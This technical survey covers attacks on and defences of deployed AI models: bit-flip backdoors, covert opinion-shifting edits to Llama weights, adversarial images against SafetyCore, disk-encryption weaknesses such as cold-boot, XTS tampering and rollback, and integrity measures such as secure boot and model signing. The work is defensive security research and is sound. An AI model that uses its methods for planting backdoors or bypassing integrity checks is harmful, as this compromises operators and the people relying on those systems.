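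Changing a single bit can also create a backdoor. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested this on image classifiers, using four image datasets that included traffic signs. On average, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer 99.6% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.06%, or about six extra mistakes in 10,000 images. This attack works on full-precision models. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents a similar attack on quantised models, which store weights in fewer bits to save space.

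Changing one bit can be enough to add a backdoor because the attacker can design the trigger to suit the changed weight. For example, a weight near the end of an image classifier may control how much one visual feature counts towards one label. If the attacker makes that weight much larger, images that barely contain the feature keep their old labels, but an image with a pattern designed to activate the feature gets the attacker's label. The attacker does not need to retrain the classifier or interfere with its original training.

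The cola experiment by Yan and colleagues shows that a model can be subverted without a trigger. Changing twelve bits in Llama-3.2-3B had nearly the same effect as the adapter, shifting the model's opinion in 85.0% of cases. Part of that figure is noise, because the unchanged model also met the threshold for a shift in 12.5% of cases, and a model with twelve random changes met it in 19.3%. The attack was weaker on two larger models, at 71.8% and 62.8%. It also worked on disputed factual topics, moving a model from the scientific consensus on climate change towards doubt.

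Very little else changed. The model's error in predicting ordinary text rose by 0.06%, and the sentiment it expressed about 14 other brands moved by an average of 0.021 on a scale from −1 to 1. The overall statistics of its weights stayed almost the same. A hash of the weights would still differ, and Yan and colleagues mention checking hashes before loading a model as a defence, though they note the overhead and the limits of small devices.

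Banerjee considers systematic bias relatively easy to detect because evaluators can keep asking about politically sensitive topics. But this works only when they can guess the topic, and few people would think to test a purchasing assistant for bias about soft drinks or a corrosion detector for bias about one supplier's pipes.

### Running memory and stored files

Most of this work on changed bits concerns a model in the memory of a running machine. The usual technique is Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some rows of memory so often that electrical disturbance changes bits in neighbouring rows. The attacker therefore has to run a program on the same machine as the model and has little choice about which bits change.

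*ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable to bit flips, and that their locations differ even between identical chips from the same manufacturer. Two earlier designs for a backdoor in a small image classifier required flipping 12 and 84 specific bits, which no real chip is likely to allow. Even an attack that needs to flip only one bit usually flips others by accident, and these can ruin the backdoor.

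Roy and colleagues instead mapped the changes possible on each chip and designed the backdoor around all of them, including the accidental ones. They tested two image classifiers on three ordinary DDR4 memory chips. The trigger worked nearly 90% of the time, and accuracy on normal images stayed above 83%. The attacker must know the model, be able to study the chip in advance and be able to influence where in memory the weights go.

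These conditions could hold on a shared server, or on a robot left running unattended at its dock after someone has installed a program on it. They do not hold while the machine is off or asleep. Switching the machine off also undoes the attack, because it loads the original weights from the drive when it next starts.

An offline attacker can change any bits in an unprotected file, whether one or a million, and the changes load every time the machine starts. Memory that corrects single-bit errors doesn't help, because it receives the altered weights as valid data. The bit-flip results on how altered weights affect a model's outputs carry over, because a network with the same weights computes the same outputs whether the change happened in memory or on the drive. Some of the experiments resemble offline editing more than Rowhammer. In their main text, Yan and colleagues report how models with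 altered weights behaved, but they don't report an attack on a real memory chip.

An offline attacker gains little by altering twelve bits instead of twelve thousand, since either change produces a different hash and neither takes long to write. But the bit-flip studies show why defenders can't rely on checking a file's length, the plausibility of its weights or its average accuracy, since an altered file can pass all three checks. Checking only part of the file is also risky, because one changed bit elsewhere may be enough to compromise the model. Roy and colleagues warn that attacks on memory leave no forensic traces. An offline attack leaves the altered file behind, and anyone with a trustworthy reference copy can compare the two, at least until the attacker returns and restores the original.

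### Leaving the weights alone

The attacker may not need to alter any weights. The tampered templates, configuration files and tokenizers described earlier required changes to only a few lines or entries. Making these changes takes some knowledge of the software but little knowledge of how the model learned its task. A check of the weight file will miss changes to text in a separate file, but if the changed text is stored inside the weight file, as chat templates often are, the file's hash will change even though every weight is the same.

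An attacker can also change the computation graph, which specifies the operations a model performs and their order. For example, a graph might specify that the model takes an image, applies a filter, and passes the result to the next layer. A compiled model for a phone usually stores its graph and weights together.

DeepPayload, the attack on Android apps mentioned earlier, altered this graph by adding a component that looks for a trigger and changes the result when it finds one. The component recognised the trigger up to 93.5% of the time, and the model otherwise worked normally. An attacker using this method doesn't have to understand the original weights, but does have to take the compiled model apart and rebuild it in a form the software will accept. Inspecting only the weights would not reveal the change, but comparing a hash of the complete file with the original's would.

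Tampering can also happen before the data reach the model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* describes a 2023 attack on apps built with MLKit, Google's machine-learning toolkit for phones. The attack inserted code that altered images as the app prepared them for the model, and it succeeded against 81.56% of 320 apps. The attackers needed no knowledge of the model. On the inspection robot, a similar change could blur or darken part of each picture before the detector receives it. The model would still pass any hash check and any test that fed it clean images directly. A test with the robot's own camera and a corroded sample would be more likely to expose the fault.

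### When a copy is enough

Some attackers can get the result they want without changing the model. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) examines an Android service that detects sensitive images. Google introduced the service, SafetyCore, in November 2024. Google's Messages app uses it to blur pictures that appear to contain nudity. The detector runs on the phone so that private pictures do not have to leave it.

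The researchers found the detector on a Google Pixel 6 as an unencrypted file in a standard format. They converted it into a form that let them calculate how each pixel affected the detector's answer. The file stored the weights as 8-bit integers, but it also contained the values needed to approximate the full-precision weights, and the reconstructed model behaved almost identically to the original.

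The researchers used this copy to slightly alter three harmless pictures so that the detector would classify them as explicit. When they sent the pictures to an Android phone, the Messages app blurred all three. The same method can make the detector miss an explicit image, although for ethical reasons the researchers did not illustrate that case. They report that all Android devices share the model, so a picture prepared with a copy from one phone could also be misclassified on others.

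The stored model stayed the same throughout, so the SafetyCore case is evidence about copying a model and manipulating its inputs. It does not show that anyone could install an altered detector on the phone. Guyomard and colleagues note that a backdoor may be unnecessary here, because altered pictures achieve the same effect without retraining. However, an altered picture may fail against the next version of the model, and saving the picture in a compressed format removes part of the alteration.

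The study also shows how an attacker can acquire the knowledge that the weight-editing attacks require. Bit-flip researchers generally assume that the attacker has full access to the model, which anyone holding an unencrypted drive already has.

### Where attacks outnumber defences

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* covers 71 papers on models that run on phones and other small devices, which gives a rough picture of where researchers have focused. Of the 71 papers, 17 present attacks, 44 present defences, and the other ten appear to be earlier surveys. The table gives the paper's counts by type of threat.

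| Threat | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive inputs | 6 | 0 |
| Theft of the model | 4 | 27 |
| Exposure of private data | 2 | 10 |
| Physical attacks, such as measuring timing | 2 | 3 |
| Tampering with the model or its processing | 2 | 3 |
| Loss of availability, such as draining the battery | 1 | 0 |

Attacks outnumber defences for deceptive inputs (the method used against SafetyCore) and for availability. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers that matched its search terms and tested a method on devices of this kind, so a zero does not mean that no defence exists. Guyomard and colleagues, for example, discuss training a model on deceptive examples, which makes it more resistant but often less accurate.

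The defence papers mainly address theft, perhaps because companies that sell models have a commercial reason to pay for that protection. Tampering has slightly more defence papers than attack papers, but five papers are too few to show that defenders are ahead. The defences also depend on the machine being on. IoTCloak, for example, uses a processor feature to block unauthorised writes to the memory holding the model, and hashes the data that the feature cannot cover. The feature cannot block writes while the processor is off, so if a visitor alters the stored model on Saturday, IoTCloak could protect the altered version on Monday unless its hash check catches the change first.

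## Does encrypting the storage protect the model?

Encryption hides the files on the inspection robot's drive from a visitor who doesn't have the key. It is less effective at preventing changes to those files, and an attacker can also target the key.

### Captured drones

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small NVIDIA computer for running AI models, in the wreckage. Ukrainian officials told the New York Times that the module was not encrypted, according to Meduza's summary of the newspaper's investigation, *NYT* (2026). The officials said experts could view the terrain images that helped the drone stay on course and tell from its code what kinds of targets it would recognise.

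The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from one side in a war. The officials showed reporters two other wrecks, and the reporters photographed an NVIDIA module in each. The photographs confirm the hardware but can't show whether its storage was encrypted. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) relies on the Times for this finding, and Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, attributes it to Ukrainian investigators, so neither independently confirms it. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reports the same type of module in a Russian cruise missile, which suggests that Russia uses the module in several weapons but isn't evidence about encryption.

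The officials described images and code but did not say that anyone had extracted the weights. Weights on the same unencrypted storage would be just as easy to copy, and experts could use them to test which decoys or camouflage would fool the drone. NVIDIA's software for the module includes disk encryption. If the officials are right, the drone's builders either chose not to use it or failed to set it up.

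In December 2026 Dmitry Kuzyakin, a designer at the Russian drone developer Centre for Integrated Unmanned Solutions, claimed a similar success against the Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine uses. He told the state news agency TASS that engineers had broken into its control system. According to Life.ru's *Сон разума* (2026), they put the drone's electronic "brain" into a kind of sleep, studied its behaviour in a virtual environment and gained access to protocols, libraries and data. Kuzyakin offered no technical evidence, and no independent confirmation seems to have appeared. The drone may also contain less AI than the claim suggests. In October, according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), Kuzyakin said that the Hornet used preset algorithms for navigation and object recognition instead of "smart AI".

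Life.ru does not mention whether the Hornet's storage was encrypted. Encryption might not have helped much. If a drone can start without a password, engineers who have the whole drone can switch it on, let it decrypt its own software and feed it simulated camera images.

### Where the key waits

Full-disk encryption scrambles data on its way to the drive and unscrambles it on the way back, so the program that runs the model sees an ordinary weight file. Most systems encrypt the drive with a random key and store that key on the same drive, encrypted with a second secret. A person can type the second secret as a password, or a TPM or a server can supply it automatically. While the machine is on, the drive key usually stays in working memory because the encryption software needs it for every read and write.

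| What unlocks the drive | Attacker has only the drive | Attacker has the whole machine, switched off | Can it restart unattended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typed password | Has to guess the password | Has to guess the password | No |
| A TPM, automatically | Cannot practically decrypt it | Can switch it on and let it unlock itself | Yes |
| A TPM and a PIN | Cannot practically decrypt it | Has to guess the PIN, and the TPM limits the guesses | No |
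| A server on the site's network | Cannot practically decrypt it | Needs the server to release the key | Yes, if connected |

A strong password protects the model well while the robot is off. But after a power failure, the robot stays off until someone arrives to type the password, so operators of remote or unattended machines tend to prefer automatic unlocking.

A TPM can be set to release the drive's encryption key only if the machine has started the expected software. This stops a thief who removes the drive or starts the robot from a USB stick, but not one who takes the whole robot and turns it on. The robot then decrypts its drive as usual, and only the login screen and any protections on its ports and memory stand in the thief's way. On some computers with a separate TPM chip, researchers have also read the key from the wires as it travelled to the processor.

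A server can withhold the key from a robot that the operator has reported stolen. This works well for a robot that always starts within reach of the plant's network, but the server may still release the key if a visitor switches the robot on in its own shed.

The builders of an attack drone could load the key just before launch and keep it only in working memory. A crash that disconnected the battery would soon erase the key. But Meduza reports that some of the drones used against Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and stayed largely intact. If somebody found such a drone while its battery still worked, the key would be in memory.

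### Recovering a key from memory

Some data remains in working memory briefly after the power fails. In a cold-boot attack, someone reads that data before it fades. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on AI accelerators, which are chips designed to run models quickly, describes two versions. The attacker can restart the machine in an abnormal way and read its memory, or remove the memory chips and connect them to another computer.

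How long data stay in memory without power depends on the chip and its temperature. Heat speeds up the loss, and enough cold can effectively stop it, according to *We Can Remember It for You Wholesale* (Saxena and Voris, 2009). Saxena and Voris filled the memory of four small radio tags, 512 bytes each, with a random-looking pattern, disconnected the power for up to a minute and counted how many bits had changed. At room temperature, the tags lost less than 1% of the pattern in the first 15 seconds. After 25 to 30 seconds the data had gone completely, and the half of the bits that still matched did so by chance. Other researchers have used this loss as a rough timer.

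These times do not apply to an AI machine. The tags used SRAM, a fast type of memory that processors also contain, while the main memory of most computers is DRAM, which stores data differently. The experiment still shows why an attacker may succeed with an imperfect copy, especially when the target is a key.

Suppose 1% of the bits in memory have changed at random. A 256-bit key would then contain two or three wrong bits on average, and the chance that it contained no more than three would be about 75%. There are about 2.8 million ways to change up to three bits, and a laptop can try them all in seconds. The weights are harder to repair. At the same error rate, about 15% of 16-bit weights would contain at least one wrong bit, and the attacker couldn't tell which. It is easier to recover the key and use it to decrypt a perfect copy of the model from the drive.

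Large AI accelerators often have DRAM in the same package as the processor, which leaves no exposed connection for an attacker to tap. Lee and colleagues note that some security analyses therefore treat this memory as trusted. They also describe two attacks that researchers demonstrated on SRAM inside general-purpose processors. One exploited the SRAM's separate power supply to preserve its data, and the other recovered a secret that had left an imprint on the memory cells. Lee and colleagues think the same methods might work on AI accelerators.

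A suspended machine keeps its memory powered, so the attacker can open the case, prepare the equipment and cool the chips before any data start to fade. They may not need to remove the chips. In 2020 the researcher Björn Ruytenberg described Thunderspy, a set of flaws that let someone who had a few minutes alone with a laptop read its data through the Thunderbolt port, even if the laptop was locked or asleep and its drive was encrypted.

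Switching the robot off well before leaving it removes most of this risk. Where that is impractical, software such as TRESOR can keep the drive key in the processor's registers instead of main memory, which makes a cold-boot attack on the key much harder. But the loaded weights stay in memory, and a later attack extracted TRESOR's key by using a port to insert code into the running system.

### When the weights outlast the power

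Most accelerators reload the weights from a drive each time they start, but some designs keep them on the chip in non-volatile memory, which holds data without power. For example, the company Mythic has developed chips that store weights in flash memory and perform calculations there.

In these chips, the weight is the ease with which current flows through a memory cell, called its conductance. The chip applies the model's inputs as voltages, and the currents from a column of cells add up to the result:

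output current = conductance 1 × voltage 1 + conductance 2 × voltage 2 + …

This saves the energy that other chips use to move weights between memory and processor, but it makes encryption difficult. The sum is correct only if each cell holds the actual weight, because an encrypted weight would produce a meaningless current. Decrypting the weights before each use would require moving them again, which the design is meant to avoid. Disk encryption can protect the installation file on a drive, but not the weights in the chip.

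To read those weights, an attacker needs access to the chip's internal circuits. If a test interface exposes one layer of the model, the attacker can apply a voltage to one input at a time and measure the resulting currents. Without such an interface, the attacker may need a laboratory. Lee and colleagues describe fine probes that can read particular memory locations and imaging methods that can reveal a chip's entire layout.

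Changes to the weights could also be harder to detect. A hash check works only if the bits are read exactly, but an analogue cell gives slightly different readings each time and may drift over months. A technician who compares the robot's weights with last year's readings has to allow for small differences, and a careful attacker might keep a change within that allowance. This follows from how the chips work, but attacks on ordinary flash drives are a poor guide to how difficult it would be in practice.

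### Changing data without reading it

Encryption also leaves the stored data open to blind changes. Most disk encryption uses a mode called XTS, which divides each sector of the drive into blocks of 16 bytes. It encrypts each block separately and combines it with a value, T, that depends on the block's position:

stored block = E(original block ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here E is the encryption step, and ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Because T changes with the position, identical blocks stored in different places look unrelated once encrypted. The encrypted data take up exactly as much space as the original, so there is no room for a value that would reveal a change.

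Suppose someone changes one bit of an encrypted block in a robot's weight file. The robot later decrypts the block without an error, but all 16 bytes come out effectively random. The neighboring blocks are unaffected. If the model stores its weights as 16-bit numbers, the change replaces eight weights with effectively random values.

The effect depends on the number format. Many models use bfloat16, which works like the 16-bit format described earlier but has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits:

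value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction/128)

A number in this format has a magnitude of at least 2 when its exponent is 128 or more. Half the possible exponents are, so a random weight has about a 1 in 2 chance of being that large. The chance that at least one of the eight weights is that large is 1 − (1/2)^8, or about 99.6%. Most weights in a trained model are much smaller than 1.

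Each random weight has a 1 in 4 chance of an exponent of 192 or more, which makes its magnitude at least 2^65, or about 37 billion billion. At least one of the eight weights is that large about 90% of the time. Such a weight can overwhelm everything else in a calculation, so changing a single encrypted block is a fairly reliable way to damage a bfloat16 model, more reliable than the scattered random bit flips described earlier. The damage might stay hidden for a while if the weight is seldom used, for example because it belongs to a rare word in a language model.

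The inspection robot's detector is more likely to store its weights as 8-bit integers to save space. One altered block would then randomise 16 weights, but none could fall outside the normal range. The detector might get slightly worse or show no obvious change, and a check for implausibly large weights would find nothing.

The visitor can't choose the new weights in either case. They could keep changing blocks and watching what the robot does, but they would be very unlikely to find a combination that made it ignore one paint mark and otherwise work normally. Someone without the key can therefore still damage a model encrypted with XTS, but it is impractical for them to make it misbehave in a specific way they have chosen.

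Other encryption modes can give an attacker much more control. In counter mode, which some software uses to encrypt individual files, flipping a bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit of the decrypted file. An attacker who had studied the same model on another robot could flip one bit to create the kind of backdoor that Li, Meng and colleagues demonstrated, without learning the key. CBC, an older mode for disks, gives an attacker a level of control between the other two. Changing one encrypted block scrambles that block but flips chosen bits in the next, so an attacker who knows the original weights can set eight of them but randomises eight others. Knowing that a model is encrypted is therefore not enough to tell whether someone can alter it.

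### Putting old data back

An attacker who visits twice can change the data on an XTS-encrypted drive without scrambling any of it. On the first visit they copy the encrypted data, and on the second they write some or all of it back to the same locations on the drive. The old data will decrypt correctly if the operator has not changed the drive key.

Suppose the September version of the robot's detector misses corrosion on wet pipes, and the operator installs a corrected version in October. A visitor with a September copy of the drive can restore the faulty model in November. They need to know where the file is stored, but they don't need the key or any understanding of the model.

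A visitor who copies the drive on two visits can compare the copies to help find the model. Under XTS, the same data in the same place always produce the same encrypted block, so the comparison shows which parts of the drive have changed. If the operator replaced a 100-megabyte model between the visits, a changed region of about that size is an obvious candidate. Moving the file during the update makes the comparison harder, but the visitor can still restore the whole drive from the earlier copy without finding the file.

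Changing the password on an encrypted drive may not lock out someone who knows the old one. Many encryption programs replace only the password-locked copy of the drive key and leave the key itself the same, so someone with the old password and an old copy of the locked key can still decrypt the drive. If the owner changed the password because someone had learned it, the owner should also generate a new drive key and encrypt the data again.

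### Adding an integrity check

Authenticated encryption adds a check value that only someone with the key can calculate. On Linux, which many robots run, dm-crypt encrypts the drive and dm-integrity provides space for each sector's check value. When a program reads a sector, the system recalculates the value and, if it doesn't match the stored one, returns a read error instead of random data.

This prevents the damage in the XTS example from reaching the model unnoticed. The check can also cover the sector's position, so an attacker can't move a valid sector elsewhere undetected. A 32-byte check value for each 4,096-byte sector takes up only about 0.8% of the drive. In its usual mode, dm-integrity also writes data twice so that a power cut can't leave a sector and its check value mismatched. This slows down writing, but that matters little here because the robot spends far more time reading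 its model than replacing it.

The protection depends on the key. Linux can also use dm-integrity with an ordinary checksum, but this detects only accidental errors, because an attacker can replace the checksum along with the data.

Even with authenticated encryption, a visitor can stop the robot from working, because altering one sector of the weight file may be enough to prevent the model from loading.

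An attacker can also still roll data back to an earlier version. An old sector passes the check if the attacker restores its old check value with it, because both were valid when the robot wrote them. To detect this, the robot needs a record outside the drive of which version is current, such as a version counter that an attacker cannot turn back.

### The attack on TrueCrypt

The code that asks for the password is another weak point in disk encryption. It usually has to be unencrypted, because a computer can't run encrypted code before it has the key. In October 2009 the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska published a working attack on this code in TrueCrypt, then a popular tool for encrypting entire drives.

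The attacker started an unattended laptop from a prepared USB stick, which altered TrueCrypt's boot code in a minute or two. When the owner returned and typed the password, the altered code recorded it and the laptop started normally. The attacker could collect the password on a second visit, and a more complex version could have sent it over a network.

The attack got around TrueCrypt's encryption without breaking it, because the owner trusted a password screen that anyone with access to the laptop could change. Rutkowska tested laptops, but the same weakness would exist on a robot that asks for a password through similar unprotected boot code. With the password, an attacker can decrypt the model, add a backdoor and encrypt it again. Authenticated encryption would not reveal the change, because the attacker has the key and can produce valid check values. Encryption alone can therefore keep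 a model secret from someone who steals a switched-off drive, but it may not protect the model from someone with repeated access to the hardware, such as a cleaner.

This attack is harder if the laptop checks its boot code before releasing the key, which a TPM can help it do. The check does not help if the attacker takes the laptop and leaves an identical-looking one in its place. The owner types the password into the substitute, which sends it to the attacker, who can then use it to unlock the original.

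Rutkowska also published part of a discussion with one of TrueCrypt's developers, who saw the problem as one of physical security. The developer recommended keeping the laptop in a good strongbox, which an intruder would have to damage to open. Rutkowska replied that an owner with an impenetrable strongbox wouldn't need encryption. That is true of a perfect box, but an ordinary one can still be useful alongside encryption, because if the technician finds the robot's box broken on Monday, they know not to type the password.

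## How can a machine check its model when it starts again?

The TrueCrypt attack worked because the laptop ran whatever boot code was on its drive. A machine can stop this kind of attack by checking each program before running it. To protect an AI model, the checks must also cover the model files. On many machines they end with the operating system, so a visitor could still alter the model files and every check would pass.

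### From power-on to the first output

Suppose the inspection robot makes every check. When the technician switches it on at seven on Monday, five things happen:

1. The processor runs a small program that the manufacturer built into the chip and that nobody can rewrite. This program is the root of trust. It checks the digital signature of the boot loader, the first program on the drive, using a public key fixed in the chip.
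2. The boot loader checks the operating system.
3. The operating system checks the runtime code, including its settings and the public key for the model.
4. The runtime checks the model files and loads them.
5. The camera takes a picture, and the detector outputs its first boxes.

Each check has to finish before the next program runs. If a visitor replaced the runtime on Saturday, the robot stops at step 3. If they also replaced the operating system with one that accepts the new runtime, the robot stops at step 2. But if the robot's builders left out step 3, the visitor could install a runtime that skips the model check, and the robot would start normally.

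### Refusing, recording and withholding a key

The first steps are an example of secure boot, in which a machine runs only code that has an approved signature. In measured boot, the machine hashes each program before running it and records the hash in the TPM, but runs the program whatever the hash is. The TPM combines each new hash with the value already in its record:

new value = hash(old value followed by the hash of the next program)

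Software can add to this record but can't set it to a chosen value. A malicious boot loader can't erase its own hash, which the code in the chip recorded before the boot loader started. The record normally clears only when the machine restarts. But on some boards with a separate TPM chip, an attacker who can reach the wiring can reset the TPM without restarting the machine, then send it the hashes of approved software.

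Sealing lets a TPM release the drive's key only to the expected software. The TPM encrypts the key together with an expected value of the record, and later compares that value with the current one.

| Method | If a visitor has replaced the boot loader | If the operator installs an approved update |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | The robot does not start | The robot starts, because the developer signed the update |
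| Measured boot | The robot starts, and the record differs from the expected value | The robot starts, and the operator has to revise the expected value |
| Sealing | The TPM withholds the key, so the drive stays locked | The TPM withholds the key unless the operator has sealed it to the new value |

A measured-boot record is useful only if something checks it. A distant verifier can do so through remote attestation, but this requires a connection. Sealing the drive's encryption key to the record works without a network, which suits a robot that may start out of range. It also makes updates riskier. If a technician updates the boot loader and forgets to reseal the key, the robot can't decrypt its drive. Operators usually keep a recovery key for this, but anyone who finds that key can decrypt the drive without the TPM.

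### How developers sign models

Model developers have had a common signature format only since 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues developed it with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, and describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025). The signing program lists all the model's files and their hashes in a manifest, signs the manifest, and saves the signature in a separate file. One signature can therefore cover the weights, configuration files and tokenizer without changing any of them.

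CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends signing a single manifest that lists the hash of each file, rather than signing each file separately. With separate signatures, an attacker might combine the weights from one version with the class names from another, and every signature would still be valid. To verify a model, a program checks the manifest's signature, hashes the files on the drive and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. The model passes only if every hash matches.

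A developer can sign models with a long-lived private key, but an attacker who steals the key can sign malicious models. The alternative is Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate tied to an identity, such as a company's account. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the main signing tool, Sigstore also records each signing in a public log that only allows additions. A developer who monitors the log can find signatures that somebody else made in its name.

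NVIDIA is the largest documented adopter. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype that automatically signs models when their authors upload them to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. IBM signs its Granite models, though its *Signature verification* still calls the feature experimental. The signing tool's October 2025 release is also labelled "alpha", meaning it is at an early stage.

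These adopters mainly describe how to sign models and check downloads. They do not give figures for how many deployed machines repeat the check at startup, when it would reveal a change made while the machine was idle. CoSAI recommends verifying a model just before loading it from the drive, and Mihai Maruseac, a Google engineer who works on the standard, advises users to "verify it every time you use it".

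### What a model signature leaves out

A signature covers only the files that the developer included. That includes the chat template if it was in the model's folder, but not a prompt template inside the robot's own software or an adapter that the operator later downloads to another folder. An adapter added to the signed folder should make the check fail, because the manifest doesn't list it. IBM tells users to make sure, before they verify a model, that nobody has added, removed or changed any files.

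The tool ignores some locations, including the files developers use to track versions. In December 2025 a contributor, ralphbean (2025), proposed that it also ignore files containing signatures and later statements about the model, so that people could add such statements without invalidating the original signature. A visitor could hide a file under one of the ignored names, but it would do nothing unless a program loaded it. The safest runtime therefore loads only files listed in the manifest.

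Legitimate changes also invalidate a signature. CoSAI calls for a new signature whenever somebody fine-tunes or quantises a model. The inspection robot's detector has probably been through both, and somebody then compiled it for the robot's chip, so the original developer's signature no longer matches the file on the drive. Whoever made the final version has to sign it, and the robot needs that signer's public key.

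A signature can't reveal changes made before signing, so CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends, in case an insider alters the model before publication. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif notes that Sigstore's signatures also do not cover where the training data came from or what the model outputs once it is running.

The program that verifies the model needs protection too. Verification in NVIDIA's instructions ends with the message "Verification succeeded", and a visitor could install a replacement program that displays this message for every model. NVIDIA recommends checking the verification tool's hash when downloading it. On the robot, the operating system has to repeat this check at every start, as part of step 3.

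### How long the check takes

Hashing time is the size of the model divided by the speed at which the machine can read and hash it. The speeds in the table are assumptions, and the slowest matches the drive in the earlier copying example. The 131 GB model is about the size of a signed version of Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's catalogue.

| Model | At 0.5 GB/s | At 2 GB/s | At 20 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's detector, 100 MB | 0.2 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 0.005 seconds |
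| Language model, 131 GB | 4 minutes 22 seconds | 66 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| Frontier model, 1 TB | 33 minutes | 500 seconds | 50 seconds |

The robot can check its detector at every start without a noticeable delay. Hashing a terabyte model at 2 GB/s takes 500 seconds (over eight minutes), so an operator may be tempted to skip the check. CoSAI suggests dividing very large files into portions so that a machine can hash several at once. Ten processor cores that each hash 2 GB/s could together reach 20 GB/s, but only if the drives can supply data that fast.

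A hash tree lets the machine check each part of a model as it reads it. Suppose the developer divides a terabyte into blocks of 4,096 bytes, which gives about 244 million blocks, and computes a 32-byte hash of each. A 4,096-byte node has room for 128 of these hashes. The developer then hashes the nodes, puts those hashes into a smaller set of nodes, and repeats this until only one node remains:

244 million blocks → 1.9 million nodes → 14,902 nodes → 117 nodes → 1 node

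The tree has four levels of nodes and takes up about 7.9 GB, or 0.8% of the model's size. The developer signs the root hash, which is the hash of the top node. When the runtime reads a block, it hashes the block and compares the result with the entry in the node above. It then checks each node the same way, up to the signed root hash. At 2 GB/s, hashing one block and four nodes takes about 10 microseconds. The runtime can often skip the upper levels, because it has already checked them and they fit into 62 MB of memory.

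If someone changes one weight, the hash of its block changes. To hide this, they would have to update every node above that block in the hash tree, including the root, and they cannot sign a new root hash. Linux and Android already use hash trees to check system files.

How much time a hash tree saves depends on the model. Many models use almost all their weights for every output, so the machine has to check nearly every block before the first answer. It can hash while it reads, but a hash tree takes slightly more total work than one hash of the whole file. A hash tree saves more time if the runtime loads only part of the model at first, which is possible when the model uses different groups of weights for different inputs.

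### Stopping an old model from coming back

None of these checks alone detects a rollback to an older model, because the older model's signature and hash tree are still valid. NVIDIA lists the model's version only as an example of optional information that a signature might include. Even a signed version number doesn't help unless the robot can compare it with a trustworthy record of the current version.

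A version counter, a number held in the TPM or the processor that can only increase, provides that record. Suppose the September detector that misses corrosion on wet pipes is version 7 and the October correction is version 8. The robot verifies version 8, confirms that it runs and then raises the counter to 8. If a visitor restores the September detector in November, the runtime does not load it because 7 is lower than 8. The robot should raise the counter last. If it raised the counter first and lost power during the installation, it might be left with only version 7, which it could no longer load.

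The counter has to cover the software as well as the model. A visitor could restore the whole September drive, including an old runtime that has no counter check. Secure boot would accept that runtime because its signature is valid. Sealing might not stop it either, because the September drive contains an old sealed copy of the drive key, which the TPM would release to the September software. The operator can prevent this by sealing the key to the counter's value as well as to the startup record. Once the counter is raised, the TPM will no longer release the key from any older sealed copy.

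If an attacker can reset the counter, old versions become acceptable again. A counter stored in an ordinary file returns to its old value when the attacker restores an earlier copy of the drive. Some processors count by burning fuses, which are tiny links in the chip. Burned fuses cannot be repaired, so the count cannot be reset, but each chip has a limited number of them. If the TPM is a separate chip, an attacker could also replace it with a new one whose counter starts low. The new TPM could not release the sealed drive key, so this works only on a robot that uses the TPM's counter without sealing the key.

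A remote verifier can have the same problem. If the plant restores its verification server from a September backup, the server's list of current versions also goes back to September, and the server accepts version 7.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that defeats version checks on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The researchers used a flaw in firmware decryption to run their own code on the chip's security processor, then used flaws in its fuse controller to extract a root secret. To stop outdated firmware from passing as current, AMD processors combine this secret with the firmware version to produce the key that signs attestation reports. But anyone with the secret can calculate the key for any version and make an outdated machine appear up to date.

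### When every check succeeds

A file can change after it is checked but before it is used. If the runtime reads the weight file once to hash it and again to load it, a device that a visitor has fitted between the drive and the computer could supply the original file the first time and an altered one the second. The runtime can prevent this by reading the file into memory once, then hashing and using that copy. A hash tree also prevents this if the runtime uses each block directly after checking it.

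The copy of the model in memory can still change after the startup check. If a robot restarts every three weeks, its last check may be almost three weeks old. A robot that wakes from sleep doesn't check its model again, because it continues with the programs and weights that were in memory.

Flaws in the startup code can make a check succeed when it should fail. *Mior* (2026) presents a software attack on AMD servers, whose security processor sets up the protections for memory when the server starts. The attack redirects the security processor's reads and writes from the real memory to a device the attacker controls. The startup checks pass even though the real memory lacks the protections. Malicious software on the server can then read and change protected data or forge attestation reports.

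A visitor can also leave the software unchanged and add hardware that none of these checks covers, such as a device that blurs the camera's pictures before they reach the computer. The robot could compare its connected parts with a stored list, but a device that only reads or alters signals on a wire may not show up as a connected part.

### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025 researchers used added hardware to break trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are among the strongest protections available on servers. A TEE is an isolated area of a computer in which the processor encrypts data before storing it in memory, so that even the operating system cannot read it. Intel's server versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. A TEE can also use remote attestation to prove which software it is running.

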